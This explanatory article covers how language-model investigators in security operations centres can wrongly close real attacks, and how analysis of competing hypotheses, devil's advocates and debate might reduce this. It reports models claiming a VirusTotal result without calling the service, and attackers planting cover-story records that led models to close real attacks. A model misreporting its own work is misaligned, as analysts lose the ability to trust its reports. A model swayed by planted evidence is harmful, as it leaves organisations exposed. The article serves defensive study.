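# Analysis of competing hypotheses, devil's advocates and debate in security investigations run by language models

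## How a model investigator comes to close a real attack

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Its detection software raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, and someone then has to find out whether the activity was an attack or ordinary work. Language models now do part of that job. A model searches the logs, weighs what it finds, and either passes the alert to a human analyst or closes it as harmless. Sometimes it closes an alert about a real attack. Researchers have tried to make this error rarer with three methods borrowed from human practice: analysis of competing hypotheses (which comes from intelligence work), the devil's advocate, and debate.

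Security teams turn to automation because of the volume of alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. A security team of nine faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About one in ten thousand was linked to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were what practitioners call benign triggers, meaning the detection rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate reason. The data come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so the exact proportions will differ elsewhere.

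### One alert, from detection to verdict

In an invented example, a file server sends 40 gigabytes of encrypted data to an outside address at 02:10, and a rule against data theft fires. The most likely explanation is a backup. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 practitioners, includes a security manager's account of a real case in which a language model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as suspicious because it had no information about the schedule. But a thief who copies data at night leaves much the same trace.

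The model investigator starts with little more than the name of the rule, a time and a host. It queries the central log store, called a SIEM (security information and event management system). It might search for other alerts the server raised that week, who logged in before the transfer, and whether the server had ever sent data to that address. Each result can lead to another query. At some point the model stops and outputs a verdict with a written justification.

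Elastic, which sells such a log store, has published the procedure it sets for its own investigator. If a suspicious file is involved, the model first looks up the file's fingerprint on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many antivirus engines. It then searches the logs for activity that would support the suspicion, checks the finding against published research and reaches a verdict. It finds out who is on call, opens a case and sets up a chat channel for the responders only if it confirms a threat.

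Most alerts never get that far. In tier-1 triage, the first stage of the work, an alert is either closed or escalated to more senior analysts for deeper investigation. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, which makes a wrong closure much worse than a wrong escalation. If the model escalates the backup, an analyst spends some minutes looking up the schedule and closes the alert. But the theft goes on if the model closes that alert, and nobody has a reason to reopen it.

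Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted models to risk false alarms rather than missed attacks. One security chief described how their concern had changed: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

That preference has a limit, because analysts can read only so many alerts in a day. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, scores each detection system by the share of attacks it finds before raising ten false alarms a day. Models also make the opposite error. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) describes models that flagged a lot of harmless activity as attacks, apparently because of unusual names and high volumes. A method that only makes a model more suspicious will therefore catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms than analysts can read. A better method would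 help the model distinguish attacks from harmless activity.

### Counting the two errors

Some arithmetic keeps these possibilities apart. Suppose a model investigator decides 10,000 alerts, 100 of which come from attacks. The counts are invented.

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless alerts | 130 | 9,770 | 9,900 |
| All alerts | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

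*Recall* is the share of attack alerts that the model escalates, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of attack alerts that it wrongly closes, here 30%, and equals one minus recall. *Precision* is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, here 70 of 200, or 35%. The model sends 200 of the 10,000 alerts, or 2%, to analysts.

The model's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct, is 98.4%. A rule that closes every alert would score 99%, because it gets all 9,900 harmless alerts right, but it would miss the 70 attack alerts that the model caught. At the Illinois centre's rate of one attack alert in ten thousand, the same rule would score 99.99% and send analysts no work. The share of closed alerts that are harmless can also mislead. It is 99.7% in the table, even though the model closed three in ten attack alerts.

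Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how rare attacks are. If the model still escalated 70% of attack alerts and 1.3% of harmless ones, as in the table, but only one alert in ten thousand came from an attack, precision would drop from 35% to about 0.5%, while recall would stay the same. Test sets can contain a far higher share of attacks than a working centre sees. In the benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built, attacks account for 225 of 1,247 alerts, or 18%, so precision measured there will not carry over to a real queue.

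One attack can set off many alerts, so closing an attack alert does not always mean missing the attack. In November 2021 an intruder broke into a single database server at the Illinois centre, and the compromised machine set off more than a thousand alerts, 1,069 of them for one burst of login attempts. A model could have closed most of those alerts and the team would still have learned of the break-in. Canale therefore counts closed attack alerts separately from attacks left with no open alert. No investigator can make up for attacks that the alerts do not show. Yang and colleagues found that network alerts could not have revealed four of the eleven successful attacks in the period they studied.

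### What practitioners reported in 2026

The most important measure here is recall, the share of real attacks that a tool catches, but few teams track it. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, surveyed 536 security and IT professionals for the training organisation SANS. Only 25% tracked recall for their AI tools, while 45% tracked savings in time and cost. A team that tracks only savings can mistake a model that closes too many cases for a successful one.

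The tools are already common. In the same survey, 78% of respondents reported actively using AI in their security strategy, most often for incident investigation (47%). Every respondent worked for an organisation that was adopting AI or planning to, so the 78% does not describe the whole industry. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked 444 people who work in security operations and got a similar 79%, though that question also covered older kinds of machine learning. That 79% consists of 36% who had made the tools part of a defined workflow and 43% who used them without one.

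It is harder to establish how often a model decides alone. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. In Bromiley's survey, only 7% of users described their deployment as fully autonomous. The questions differ, and Dropzone has a product to sell, but the gap probably also means that many "autonomous" investigations still end with a human decision. But *REFINE* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, describes agents that close false alarms automatically in a working industrial centre. Its designers accept a change to the agents' instructions only if recall stays at 100% on the set of alerts used for tuning. This condition is strict, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents will catch new kinds of attack.

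Dropzone also reports that 55% of alerts are never investigated, and that only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every one. For many alerts, then, the fair comparison is between investigation by a model and no investigation.

In Bromiley's survey, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. They named false alarms, trouble recognising new threats, and confident output that was wrong. About two-thirds said that AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than twenty times. These answers don't distinguish wrongly closed attacks from wasted time, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate. They are consistent with respondents' low trust in AI, as 37% were confident in AI alert triage without human review and 30% in AI confirmation that a threat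 is real.

Human review may also be weaker in practice than in theory. A manager told Thurner and colleagues that when the tool works, someone skips a check because that is easier, then skips it again, until the model is making the decisions without anyone having chosen that. Others blamed time pressure, fatigue, or the coherent reasoning that can accompany a model's wrong answer.

### Why the investigator stops too early

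A benign verdict is premature when the model reaches it before the evidence justifies it. Most premature benign verdicts are still correct, because most alerts are harmless. They do harm when the alert was a real attack. Suppose the 02:10 transfer was a theft, and the record that would reveal it is a login to the server forty minutes earlier, from a country where the company has no staff. The model could go wrong in three ways.

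A model may close a real attack because it never retrieved the evidence, such as a login record. Perhaps it searches the wrong hour or misspells the server's name, gets nothing back and takes that as reassurance. An empty result shows only that one query matched nothing. Tsegai and colleagues tested five ways of organising a model's investigation on their 1,247 alerts, and the model was far more likely to close an attack alert when its searches returned nothing. Of 602 wrong closures, 211 followed investigations that retrieved no records. The model also correctly closed 937 harmless alerts after retrieving no records, which helps explain why the habit of closing alerts on empty results is easy to overlook.

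Elastic has seen models report a VirusTotal verdict on a file without having called VirusTotal. Practitioners in the interview study also described customers whose security products do not work together, so the model cannot query half of what the organisation records.

A model may underweight evidence it has already retrieved, for example by explaining away the login record on the assumption that the employee is travelling. The other 391 wrong closures in Tsegai's tests came after at least one search had returned something, but the results may not have included the decisive record. A more direct sign is that a model asked to check its own work often reinterpreted records it already had instead of fetching new ones. Under one of the two self-checking methods, it closed many attack alerts that it was initially going to escalate.

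An intruder who controls the server can plant evidence, for example by creating a scheduled job called "nightly offsite backup" before copying the data. The model finds the job, gives it reasonable weight and reaches the wrong answer because the record is false. This differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the model will read, because the job contains no instructions to the model. Canale found that putting cover stories in fields an attacker can write to caused models to close more real attacks.

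A single investigation can have more than one of these problems, but they need different fixes. More searching helps a model that has missed the login, but does little for one that has found the login and dismissed it. Against a careful intruder, more searching might even make the mistake harder to correct, if each further query turns up another false confirmation of the backup story.

### Three remedies and what each is for

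*Analysis of competing hypotheses* makes the investigator list several explanations, score every item of evidence against each of them, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. It mainly corrects for underweighted evidence. The large night-time transfer fits a backup and a theft equally well, so the investigator stops counting it in favour of the backup, and now has to count the foreign login against the backup. The method can also reveal that evidence is missing, when nothing on the list separates one explanation from another.

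A *devil's advocate* is a role, or a separate model call, that argues against the current conclusion. It can address underweighted evidence by objecting that the investigator has misread a record, and missing evidence by objecting that nobody has fetched the login history. Tsegai and colleagues designed a system with a devil's advocate and a judge. The judge is another model call that reads the conclusion and the challenge and can order another round of searches.

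In *multi-agent debate*, several instances of a model answer the question, read one another's arguments and answer again, sometimes in front of a judge. This is meant to let one instance catch what another has misread, so it too is a remedy for underweighted evidence. It can supply missing evidence only if the instances run their own searches.

Planted evidence is the hardest case for analysis of competing hypotheses, devil's advocates and debate, because all three rely on the records the investigator has collected. Someone has to raise the possibility that a record is part of the attack. For example, if the list of explanations doesn't include an intruder creating a backup job to disguise the theft of data, the job will count as evidence against theft, and even careful scoring will lead to the wrong verdict.

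## The theory: how analysis of competing hypotheses works

Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses for the CIA, where he had spent 24 years in the operations branch before moving to analysis in 1975. In the CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, his former colleague James Bruce traces Heuer's interest in how to weigh competing explanations to a dispute over Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet KGB officer who had defected to the United States. For a decade, CIA officers disagreed about whether Moscow had sent Nosenko to mislead them. Heuer read a thousand-page case against Nosenko and found it persuasive, but he changed his mind when he later read the case for him. He concluded that both sides had argued like lawyers, picking the evidence that suited the result they wanted.

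In 1984 the agency held a conference on deception, and Heuer then helped design a training course on the subject. According to Bruce, a graduate of that course soon used the new method to show that Libya had deceived American analysts about a fire at its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. This is a colleague's anecdote and is weak evidence of how well the method works, but it does indicate that the technique originated in work on cases where somebody may have arranged the evidence.

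*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for internal use between 1978 and 1986. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a procedure meant to counter what decision theorists call satisficing. An analyst who satisfices picks the answer that intuitively seems most likely, checks whether the evidence supports it, and stops if it does. This is a problem because most of the same evidence usually supports other answers too.

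### The eight steps

1. List every hypothesis worth examining. Heuer recommends a group of people with different backgrounds, who name all the possibilities before they judge any. More than about seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include assumptions, and include anything that ought to be there if the hypothesis were true but is missing.
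3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and take out evidence that fits all of them equally well, keeping a separate record of it.
5. Go down the columns and compare the hypotheses, trying to reject them rather than confirm them.
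6. Find the few items that decide the result, and ask what would follow if one of them were false, incomplete or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, including the ones that lost.
8. Name in advance the observations that would change the conclusion.

Heuer considered the matrix perhaps the most important part, because filling it in row by row, one piece of evidence at a time, is the opposite of what people naturally do. An analyst who starts from the backup hypothesis and looks for support will find some, whereas starting from one log record makes the analyst ask whether it would fit a theft just as well.

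Heuer also distinguished unproven hypotheses, which nobody has found evidence for, from disproved ones, which have positive evidence against them. Only disproof is a reason to drop a hypothesis. He used India's nuclear tests of 1998 as an example. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon, but there would have been the same lack of indications if the government were hiding its preparations. He advised analysts to ask whether evidence of something would be visible if it were true before writing that there is none.

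### Why Heuer counted the evidence against

Heuer preferred to disprove hypotheses because it is easy to list many facts consistent with any reasonable one, and the list proves nothing if the same facts also fit its rivals. But one solid fact that contradicts a hypothesis may be enough to reject it. He therefore thought the most likely hypothesis is usually the one with the fewest pieces of evidence against it, however many support the others.

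He called this ranking rough, since some evidence matters more than the rest, and told analysts that "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He thought an analyst who disagrees with the matrix has left something out of it and should add it. That advice is sensible but risky, because an analyst who dislikes a result can keep adding factors until it changes.

In *ACH0*, Good, Shrager and colleagues (2004) turned the count into a formula for a program they wrote with Heuer's help at the Palo Alto Research Center. An "I" (inconsistent) counts 1 against a hypothesis and an "II" (very inconsistent) counts 2. The analyst also gives each item of evidence a low, medium or high weight, roughly according to its quality, and the program multiplies the item's count by 0.5, 1 or 2 to match. The program ignores consistent entries. Each hypothesis's *inconsistency score* is the sum of its column,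 and the lowest score is best.

### One alert in a matrix

In an invented example, a service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person) packs a database into an archive at night and sends 4 GB to an outside address. There are three hypotheses:

- H1: a scheduled backup
- H2: theft with stolen credentials
- H3: a one-off copy that an administrator made and did not record

Suppose 95% of past alerts like this one were backups, 1% were thefts and 4% were unrecorded copies. These shares are the *priors*, the probabilities before anyone looks at the evidence.

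The investigator makes four findings, and the table gives the probability of each if the column's hypothesis were true. Heuer set no cut-offs for turning probabilities into marks, so this example uses II below 0.1, I from 0.1 to below 0.5, and C (consistent) at 0.5 or above.

| Evidence | H1: backup | H2: theft | H3: unrecorded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account used an archive tool | 0.9 (C) | 0.9 (C) | 0.9 (C) |
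| The destination is new | 0.02 (II) | 0.8 (C) | 0.3 (I) |
| There is no scheduled job on record | 0.05 (II) | 0.9 (C) | 0.7 (C) |
| The login came from the usual host | 0.9 (C) | 0.3 (I) | 0.9 (C) |
| **Score, all weights medium** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score, high weight on the login** | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The backup was the obvious explanation at the start, but it now has by far the worst score in the matrix.

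With equal weights, theft and the unrecorded copy tie. An investigator could reasonably give the login a high weight, for example because a central server recorded it, and the harmless copy would then rank first. An investigator that takes the best-ranked hypothesis as its verdict would close the alert. If it had given the high weight to the new destination instead, theft would have ranked first, with a score of 1 against 2 for the copy. Step 6 is meant to expose this kind of dependence on a single weight.

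### Diagnosticity and Bayes' rule

*Diagnosticity* is how well an item of evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses. Heuer's example is a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness, because many illnesses cause fever.

The *likelihood ratio* measures this for any two hypotheses. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help to choose between them, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the evidence helps.

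| Evidence | Theft compared with backup | Theft compared with unrecorded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Archive tool | 1 | 1 |
| New destination | 40 | 2.7 |
| No scheduled job | 18 | 1.3 |
| Usual host | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All four multiplied | 240 | 1.14 |

The archive tool looks suspicious in a written summary, but it does not help distinguish between the explanations here. The other three findings together favour theft over a backup by 240 to 1, but they barely separate theft from an unrecorded copy. More records that only rule out a backup would therefore add little. The investigator should next ask a question whose answer would differ between theft and an unrecorded copy, such as whether any of the administrators made a copy.

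Bayes' rule combines the evidence with the priors. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of each of the four findings under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. Multiplying the findings' probabilities together assumes that the findings are independent once the hypothesis is fixed.

| | H1: backup | H2: theft | H3: unrecorded copy |
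|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Probability of all four findings | 0.00081 | 0.1944 | 0.1701 |
| Prior × probability of findings | 0.00077 | 0.00194 | 0.00680 |
| Probability after the evidence | 8.1% | 20.4% | 71.5% |

An unrecorded copy is the leading explanation because unrecorded copies were four times as common as thefts to begin with. Theft fits the evidence slightly better, but not by enough to outweigh that difference.

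The same arithmetic makes step 6 precise. If the investigator stops trusting the login record and leaves it out, the probability of theft, the second-ranked hypothesis, rises from 20% to 44%. The login record counts against theft more than any other record does, so the investigator should check it again.

### When closing is justified

An unrecorded copy is the most probable explanation and is harmless, but closing the alert for that reason would mean a one-in-five chance of ignoring a theft.

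Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, call this kind of mistake consequence neglect, which means paying too much attention to how probable each possibility is and too little to how much it would matter. They argue that Heuer's technique encourages the mistake because analysts compare hypotheses to find the most likely one. They think the importance of a possibility is its probability multiplied by its consequences, and that an analyst should report the whole spread of possibilities. Heuer asks for much the same thing in step 7, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. That emphasis may matter a great deal in practice. Of the 379 declassified American intelligence estimates they examined, 200 discussed a single possibility without explaining any alternative.

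They also show how a scoring system can encourage analysts to report only the likeliest outcome. Suppose an analyst thinks one outcome is 60% likely and the other 40%. If she names the likelier outcome and earns a point when she is right, she can expect 0.6 points. If she reports both probabilities and earns 0.6 points when the first outcome happens and 0.4 when the second does, she can expect only 0.52. A model investigator that earns credit only for correct verdicts has the same incentive to leave out less likely explanations.

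A rule for closing alerts follows from comparing two costs. Closing costs nothing if the activity was harmless and costs a missed attack if it was not, so its expected cost is the probability of attack times the cost of a miss. Escalating costs one human check in either case, as long as the analyst recognises the attack. The investigator should therefore close only when:

*probability of attack × cost of a miss < cost of a human check*

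Suppose a check takes $30 of an analyst's time and a missed theft costs $30,000. The investigator can close an alert when the probability of attack is below 1 in 1,000. The expected cost of closing this alert is about $6,100, so the investigator should escalate it. Closing would make sense only if a missed theft cost less than about five times as much as a check.

The rule also means that an investigator needs positive evidence for a harmless explanation to close a case. Before any search, the probability of theft is 1% and the expected cost of closing is $300, ten times the cost of a check. Searches that find nothing leave both figures roughly unchanged.

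Such evidence is often available. If the destination were familiar and the scheduled job were on record, with the other two findings unchanged, the probability of theft would be about 1 in 13,000 and the expected cost of closing about $2. The rule would then close the alert, provided an intruder had not forged the job record.

Both costs are hard to estimate. The cost of a check includes more than wages, because an analyst with a full queue has to leave another alert unread. And if analysts recognise only some of the attacks they review, escalation is worth correspondingly less. But the rule does show that an investigator has to estimate the probability of attack, which an inconsistency score doesn't provide because it only ranks the hypotheses.

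### Objections to the theory, and replies

The inconsistency score does not include priors. Dhami et al. (2019) object that the technique gives no guidance on how to revise a prior belief given new evidence, so analysts may neglect base rates (how common each explanation is in general). In the example, treating the three hypotheses as equally likely at the start would raise the probability of theft from 20% to 53%.

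*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) describes a related problem that Frank Stech and Christopher Elsaesser of the MITRE Corporation raised. An analyst learns that a Middle Eastern country has krypton gas in its air. Uranium enrichment releases krypton, so the analyst infers a nuclear programme. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so the gas would probably be present in an oil-producing country even without a nuclear programme.

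Pope and Jøsang partly blame the question the analyst asks. "Given krypton, how likely is enrichment?" does not bring the pipelines to mind, but "If there were no enrichment, how likely is krypton?" does. They recommend the second form for evidence that is a sign of the hypothesis, such as log records. For evidence that could cause the event, such as the administrator's dismissal the day before, they recommend asking directly how the cause changes the chance of the event.

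Pope and Jøsang do, however, defend equal starting probabilities for events that happen only once, such as a particular government's decision. These events have no frequency to measure, and an analyst who sets unequal priors may introduce an opinion or count the same evidence twice. This is a fair defence of Heuer's technique in the field he designed it for, but it does not apply to security alerts, which repeat. Pope and Jøsang would themselves take base rates for repeatable events from observation. A security team has thousands of past alerts to count, but the counts may include past mistakes, since any theft the team closed as a backup is recorded as a backup.

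Another complaint is that the scores are coarse and leave out supporting evidence. Logarithms help show how much harm this does, because they turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Each finding adds a penalty to a hypothesis, equal to minus the logarithm of the finding's probability under that hypothesis. In natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1, one of 0.3 adds 1.2 and one of 0.02 adds 3.9. The inconsistency score is a rounded version of this sum. For the four findings, the exact totals are 7.1 for the backup, 1.6 for theft and 1.8 for the unrecorded copy, compared with equal-weight scores of 4, 1 and 1.

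Ignoring consistent entries causes little error when "consistent" means that the evidence was nearly certain to appear if the hypothesis is true, but more when it covers every probability from 0.5 to 1. The strongest mark of inconsistency, II, causes a larger error. Findings with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.0001 both get an II, although the second is 500 times stronger as evidence against the hypothesis.

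Good and colleagues acknowledged that the scores are crude but defended them as practical. They argued that analysts seldom have the conditional probabilities needed for an exact calculation, and that people do not consistently use impractical methods. Their program can also multiply fixed penalties (0.85 for an ordinary inconsistency) and report the results as percentages. With the high weight on the login, this version would give the backup 25%, theft 34% and the copy 41%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 8%, 20% and 71.5%. Good and colleagues warn against confusing these percentages with probabilities.

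Their point about missing numbers is strong, since the priors and likelihoods for a real alert would often be guesses. But bad guesses don't always change the decision. If the prior for theft were 0.1% instead of 1%, the final probability of theft would drop from 20% to 2.5%, but the alert would still stay open because 2.5% is 25 times the threshold for closing it.

Pope and Jøsang offer a way to record how little an analyst knows. They represent an opinion about a statement as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, together with a base rate. The probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. An investigator that has found no relevant records has a belief of 0, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 1, so its probability for theft is the base rate of 1%. Another investigator might also arrive at 1% after reading a great deal of evidence, but its opinion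 would show a lower uncertainty, a difference that the percentage alone would hide.

Some critics reject the emphasis on disproof. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, argues that the technique misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsification, and considers the evidence from trials on people unfavourable. Niemoczynski's main target is a later textbook by Randolph Pherson, who co-wrote other work with Heuer. The textbook allows an analyst to discard a hypothesis over one or a few compelling inconsistencies. Niemoczynski instead proposes a matrix for scoring how well each hypothesis explains the evidence as a whole.

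The criticism is right about cases like the database alert, where no evidence disproves any hypothesis. Even the backup hypothesis, with two strong marks against it, still has an 8% chance of being true. The criticism applies less well to Heuer's own chapter, which treats the count as a rough ranking. Choosing the hypothesis that explains the most would not solve the closing problem, since the best explanation can be harmless while the second-best is theft.

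Dependent evidence is a more serious difficulty, because it affects Bayes' rule as well as the inconsistency score. If the company is moving its backups to a new provider, the move would explain both the new destination and the missing job record, so the two findings should not count as independent evidence against the backup. If half of all backups to new destinations also lack a job record, the probability of seeing both under H1 is 0.01, ten times the figure from multiplying 0.02 by 0.05. The probability of a backup then rises from 8% to 47%, and that of theft falls from 20% to 12%. Ignoring dependence can also make a hypothesis look too likely, for example when three monitoring tools report one login and an investigator counts it three times.

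In *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (2005), Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues deal with this by turning the matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. Heuer's matrix is the simplest case, with arrows straight from hypotheses to evidence. Adding a node for "change of backup provider" between the backup hypothesis and the two findings lets the network treat the findings as connected. Valtorta and colleagues consider such nodes especially important for rumours and deception, where several reports may have one source. Their network also requires a prior for every hypothesis, and their software can recommend which evidence to collect next.

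The extension by Valtorta and colleagues requires more numbers than the simple matrix, which already needs twelve probabilities and three priors for the database alert. Every added node needs its own table, and somebody also has to think of the change of provider. Valtorta and colleagues had not yet tested the extension in real use when they described it.

None of these refinements helps if the right hypothesis is missing from the list, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses. If the list omitted the unrecorded copy, the probability of theft given the same four findings would be 72%. If it omitted theft, the probability would be 90% for the copy and 10% for the backup, and the investigator would close the alert without any sign that something was wrong. Heuer cited research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. He recommended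 the mixed group in step 1 and a rule against dropping a hypothesis, deception in particular, merely because nobody has found evidence for it.

Another remedy is to add what decision theorists call a catch-all hypothesis, which stands for everything not on the list. It is hard to use because nobody can say how likely a new destination would be under "something else". But an investigator can treat a low overall probability for the findings as a warning sign. Here, the four findings together had a probability of only about 1% across all three hypotheses, so either something unusual happened or the list is incomplete. Suppose the catch-all had a prior of 1% and the findings had a 10% probability under it. Its probability would then rise to almost 10%, and an investigator applying the closure rule would have to decide how much of that to count as attack.

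## Turning the techniques into prompts and agent roles

Building any of these methods into a model investigator requires writing instructions for the model and dividing the work into calls. A *call* is one run of the model on a given text, called the *context*. The same instruction can have different effects depending on whether the context includes the investigator's earlier reasoning.

It also matters whether a method leads to new searches. In the database alert, the investigator has four findings: the archive tool, the new destination, the missing job record and the login from the usual host. Rereading these can correct a mistake, such as counting the archive tool as a sign of theft. But it can't establish whether an administrator made the copy, because none of them contains the answer. That takes a new search, for example of the administrators' sessions on the server.

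A model can reread its evidence to correct for having given some of it too little weight, but it needs a new search to find evidence it lacks. A new search can also help against planted evidence if it reaches a source the intruder could not alter, such as a log on another machine.

### One prompt that demands rival explanations

The simplest design adds a few sentences to the investigator's instructions. For the database alert, they could read:

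> Before you give a verdict, list at least three explanations for this transfer, including one harmless explanation and one attack. For each, name a record that should exist if the explanation is true and probably would not exist otherwise. Search for that record. Report empty results too, and list every prediction you did not test.

The model might predict that an administrator who copied the database by hand would have opened a session on the server shortly before. Suppose 90% of unrecorded copies leave such a session, while only 10% of backups and thefts coincide with one. If the search finds a session, the probability of theft falls from 20% to 3%, and if it finds none, the probability rises to 56%. Both figures are well above the closing threshold of 1 in 1,000, so the alert should go to an analyst either way, but the analyst can use the search result to judge how urgent it is.

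Making the prediction first also turns an empty result into evidence. Here, the missing session counts against the hypothesis that the copy was harmless, provided the query covered the right server and hours.

This design mainly helps when evidence is missing, and it fails when the alternatives are listed only as a formality. The model lists theft because it has to, runs no search that could confirm it, and goes back to the explanation it started with. *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*, from the messaging company Slack, describes a similar problem with a prototype investigator, a prompt of about 300 words that Slack's engineers wrote in May 2025. The prototype sometimes did excellent work and sometimes jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to "question your evidence" had mixed success. Its behaviour became much more predictable once the engineers made the questioning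 a separate call with a fixed output format. This is their impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a model can easily fail to follow one instruction among many.

A model can also generate the right explanation and still not choose it. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) compares systems that diagnose problems, and scores both the final diagnosis and the best candidate each system recorded along the way. The system it proposes, which asks questions and keeps a record of its hypotheses and evidence, scored 79 out of 100 for its final answers and 89 for its best candidates. A method called tree of thoughts, which explores many lines of reasoning, recorded 21 hypotheses per case against the proposed system's 9, but scored only 62 for its final answers and 84 for its best candidates. Missing evidence may explain part of these gaps.

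Having a different agent test the hypotheses can make it harder to include alternatives only for show. In *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating attacks, a Leader agent proposes hypotheses that a search could refute, and two other agents collect evidence for and against them. The hypotheses concern missing stages of an attack or suspicious indicators, and they must refer to indicators already on file. This requirement keeps them testable, but it could exclude an explanation for which the existing records contain no clues.

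### A matrix in which code does the sums

The second design follows Heuer's procedure more closely, and gives the model only the parts that need judgement:

1. One call lists the hypotheses.
2. The investigator searches the logs and writes down each finding in neutral words.
3. A fresh call rates each finding against every hypothesis, without seeing the other findings or any verdict.
4. Ordinary code turns the ratings into numbers, adds up the columns, and repeats the sum with each finding left out.

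For the second finding, the prompt in step 3 could read:

> Finding: the server sent 4 GB to an address it had never contacted. For each explanation below, suppose it is true. How likely would this finding be? Answer C (more likely than not), I (unlikely) or II (very unlikely), and give a one-sentence reason. Do not say which explanation you believe. Explanations: a scheduled backup; theft with stolen credentials; a copy that an administrator made and did not record.

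With the ratings from the earlier matrix and equal weights, the code would produce these inconsistency scores, where the lowest is best:

| Finding left out | Backup | Theft | Unrecorded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Archive tool | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| New destination | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No scheduled job | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Usual host | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The table automates Heuer's sixth step. The unrecorded copy ranks first without the new destination, and theft ranks first without the login record. An investigator that sees this should not close the alert based on the ranking.

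The matrix addresses underweighted evidence, but by itself it only makes the investigator reread what has already been collected. A builder who also wants the investigator to retrieve new evidence has to add a rule. For example, if the top two hypotheses tie, or if leaving out one finding changes which hypothesis leads, the rule could send the investigator back to search for evidence that would separate the top two.

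The method fails if the model adjusts its ratings to fit a favourite. Suppose it favours a backup and marks the new destination C, because providers change their addresses, and the missing job C, because job records are often incomplete. Both reasons sound plausible, but the backup's score drops from 4 to 0 and it now ranks first. The code only adds up the ratings, so it does not correct the bias. Rating each finding in a fresh call makes this less likely, since the model can't see how its rating affects the totals. It does not remove the model's general expectation that night-time transfers are backups, which can still affect how it rates a finding.

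Models have already used the technique in roughly this form. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a library of written procedures adapted from a textbook by Pherson and Heuer. One procedure is analysis of competing hypotheses, with a matrix and a ranking like Heuer's. Others cover devil's advocacy and the *premortem*, in which the model assumes its leading hypothesis is wrong and works out what mistake led to that hypothesis. The models used these procedures to propose hypotheses from case files with the conclusions removed, including files on accidents and computer outages.

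The effect depended on the model. A judge model rated each model by comparing the sets of hypotheses they produced. Without the library, the models' ratings spanned about 360 points. Access to the library raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 60. Each model chose its own procedures, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of the matrix, and they measure the quality of hypotheses, not the accuracy of verdicts. Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' intermediate work and found what they call *candidate compression*, in which a model develops several plausible explanations but leaves most of them out of its final answer. In the database alert, theft might appear in the matrix but not in the summary that an analyst reads. Code can prevent that by copying the whole matrix into the report.

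### A counter-evidence rule for driverless trucks

Volvo Autonomous Solutions runs driverless mining trucks, and its engineers have to trace each failure to a cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to do much of this work. In early trials, a single agent settled too quickly on the first plausible explanation and tended to adopt whatever cause the person reporting the fault had suggested.

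The system therefore begins by rewriting the report so that it describes only what happened. If the report includes a theory about the cause, one analyst agent receives it and has to look for evidence both for and against it. The other analyst agents never see the theory and work in separate sessions, using different methods of fault analysis. All of them start from a shared timeline of the truck's recording and can query the logs and the code for more information.

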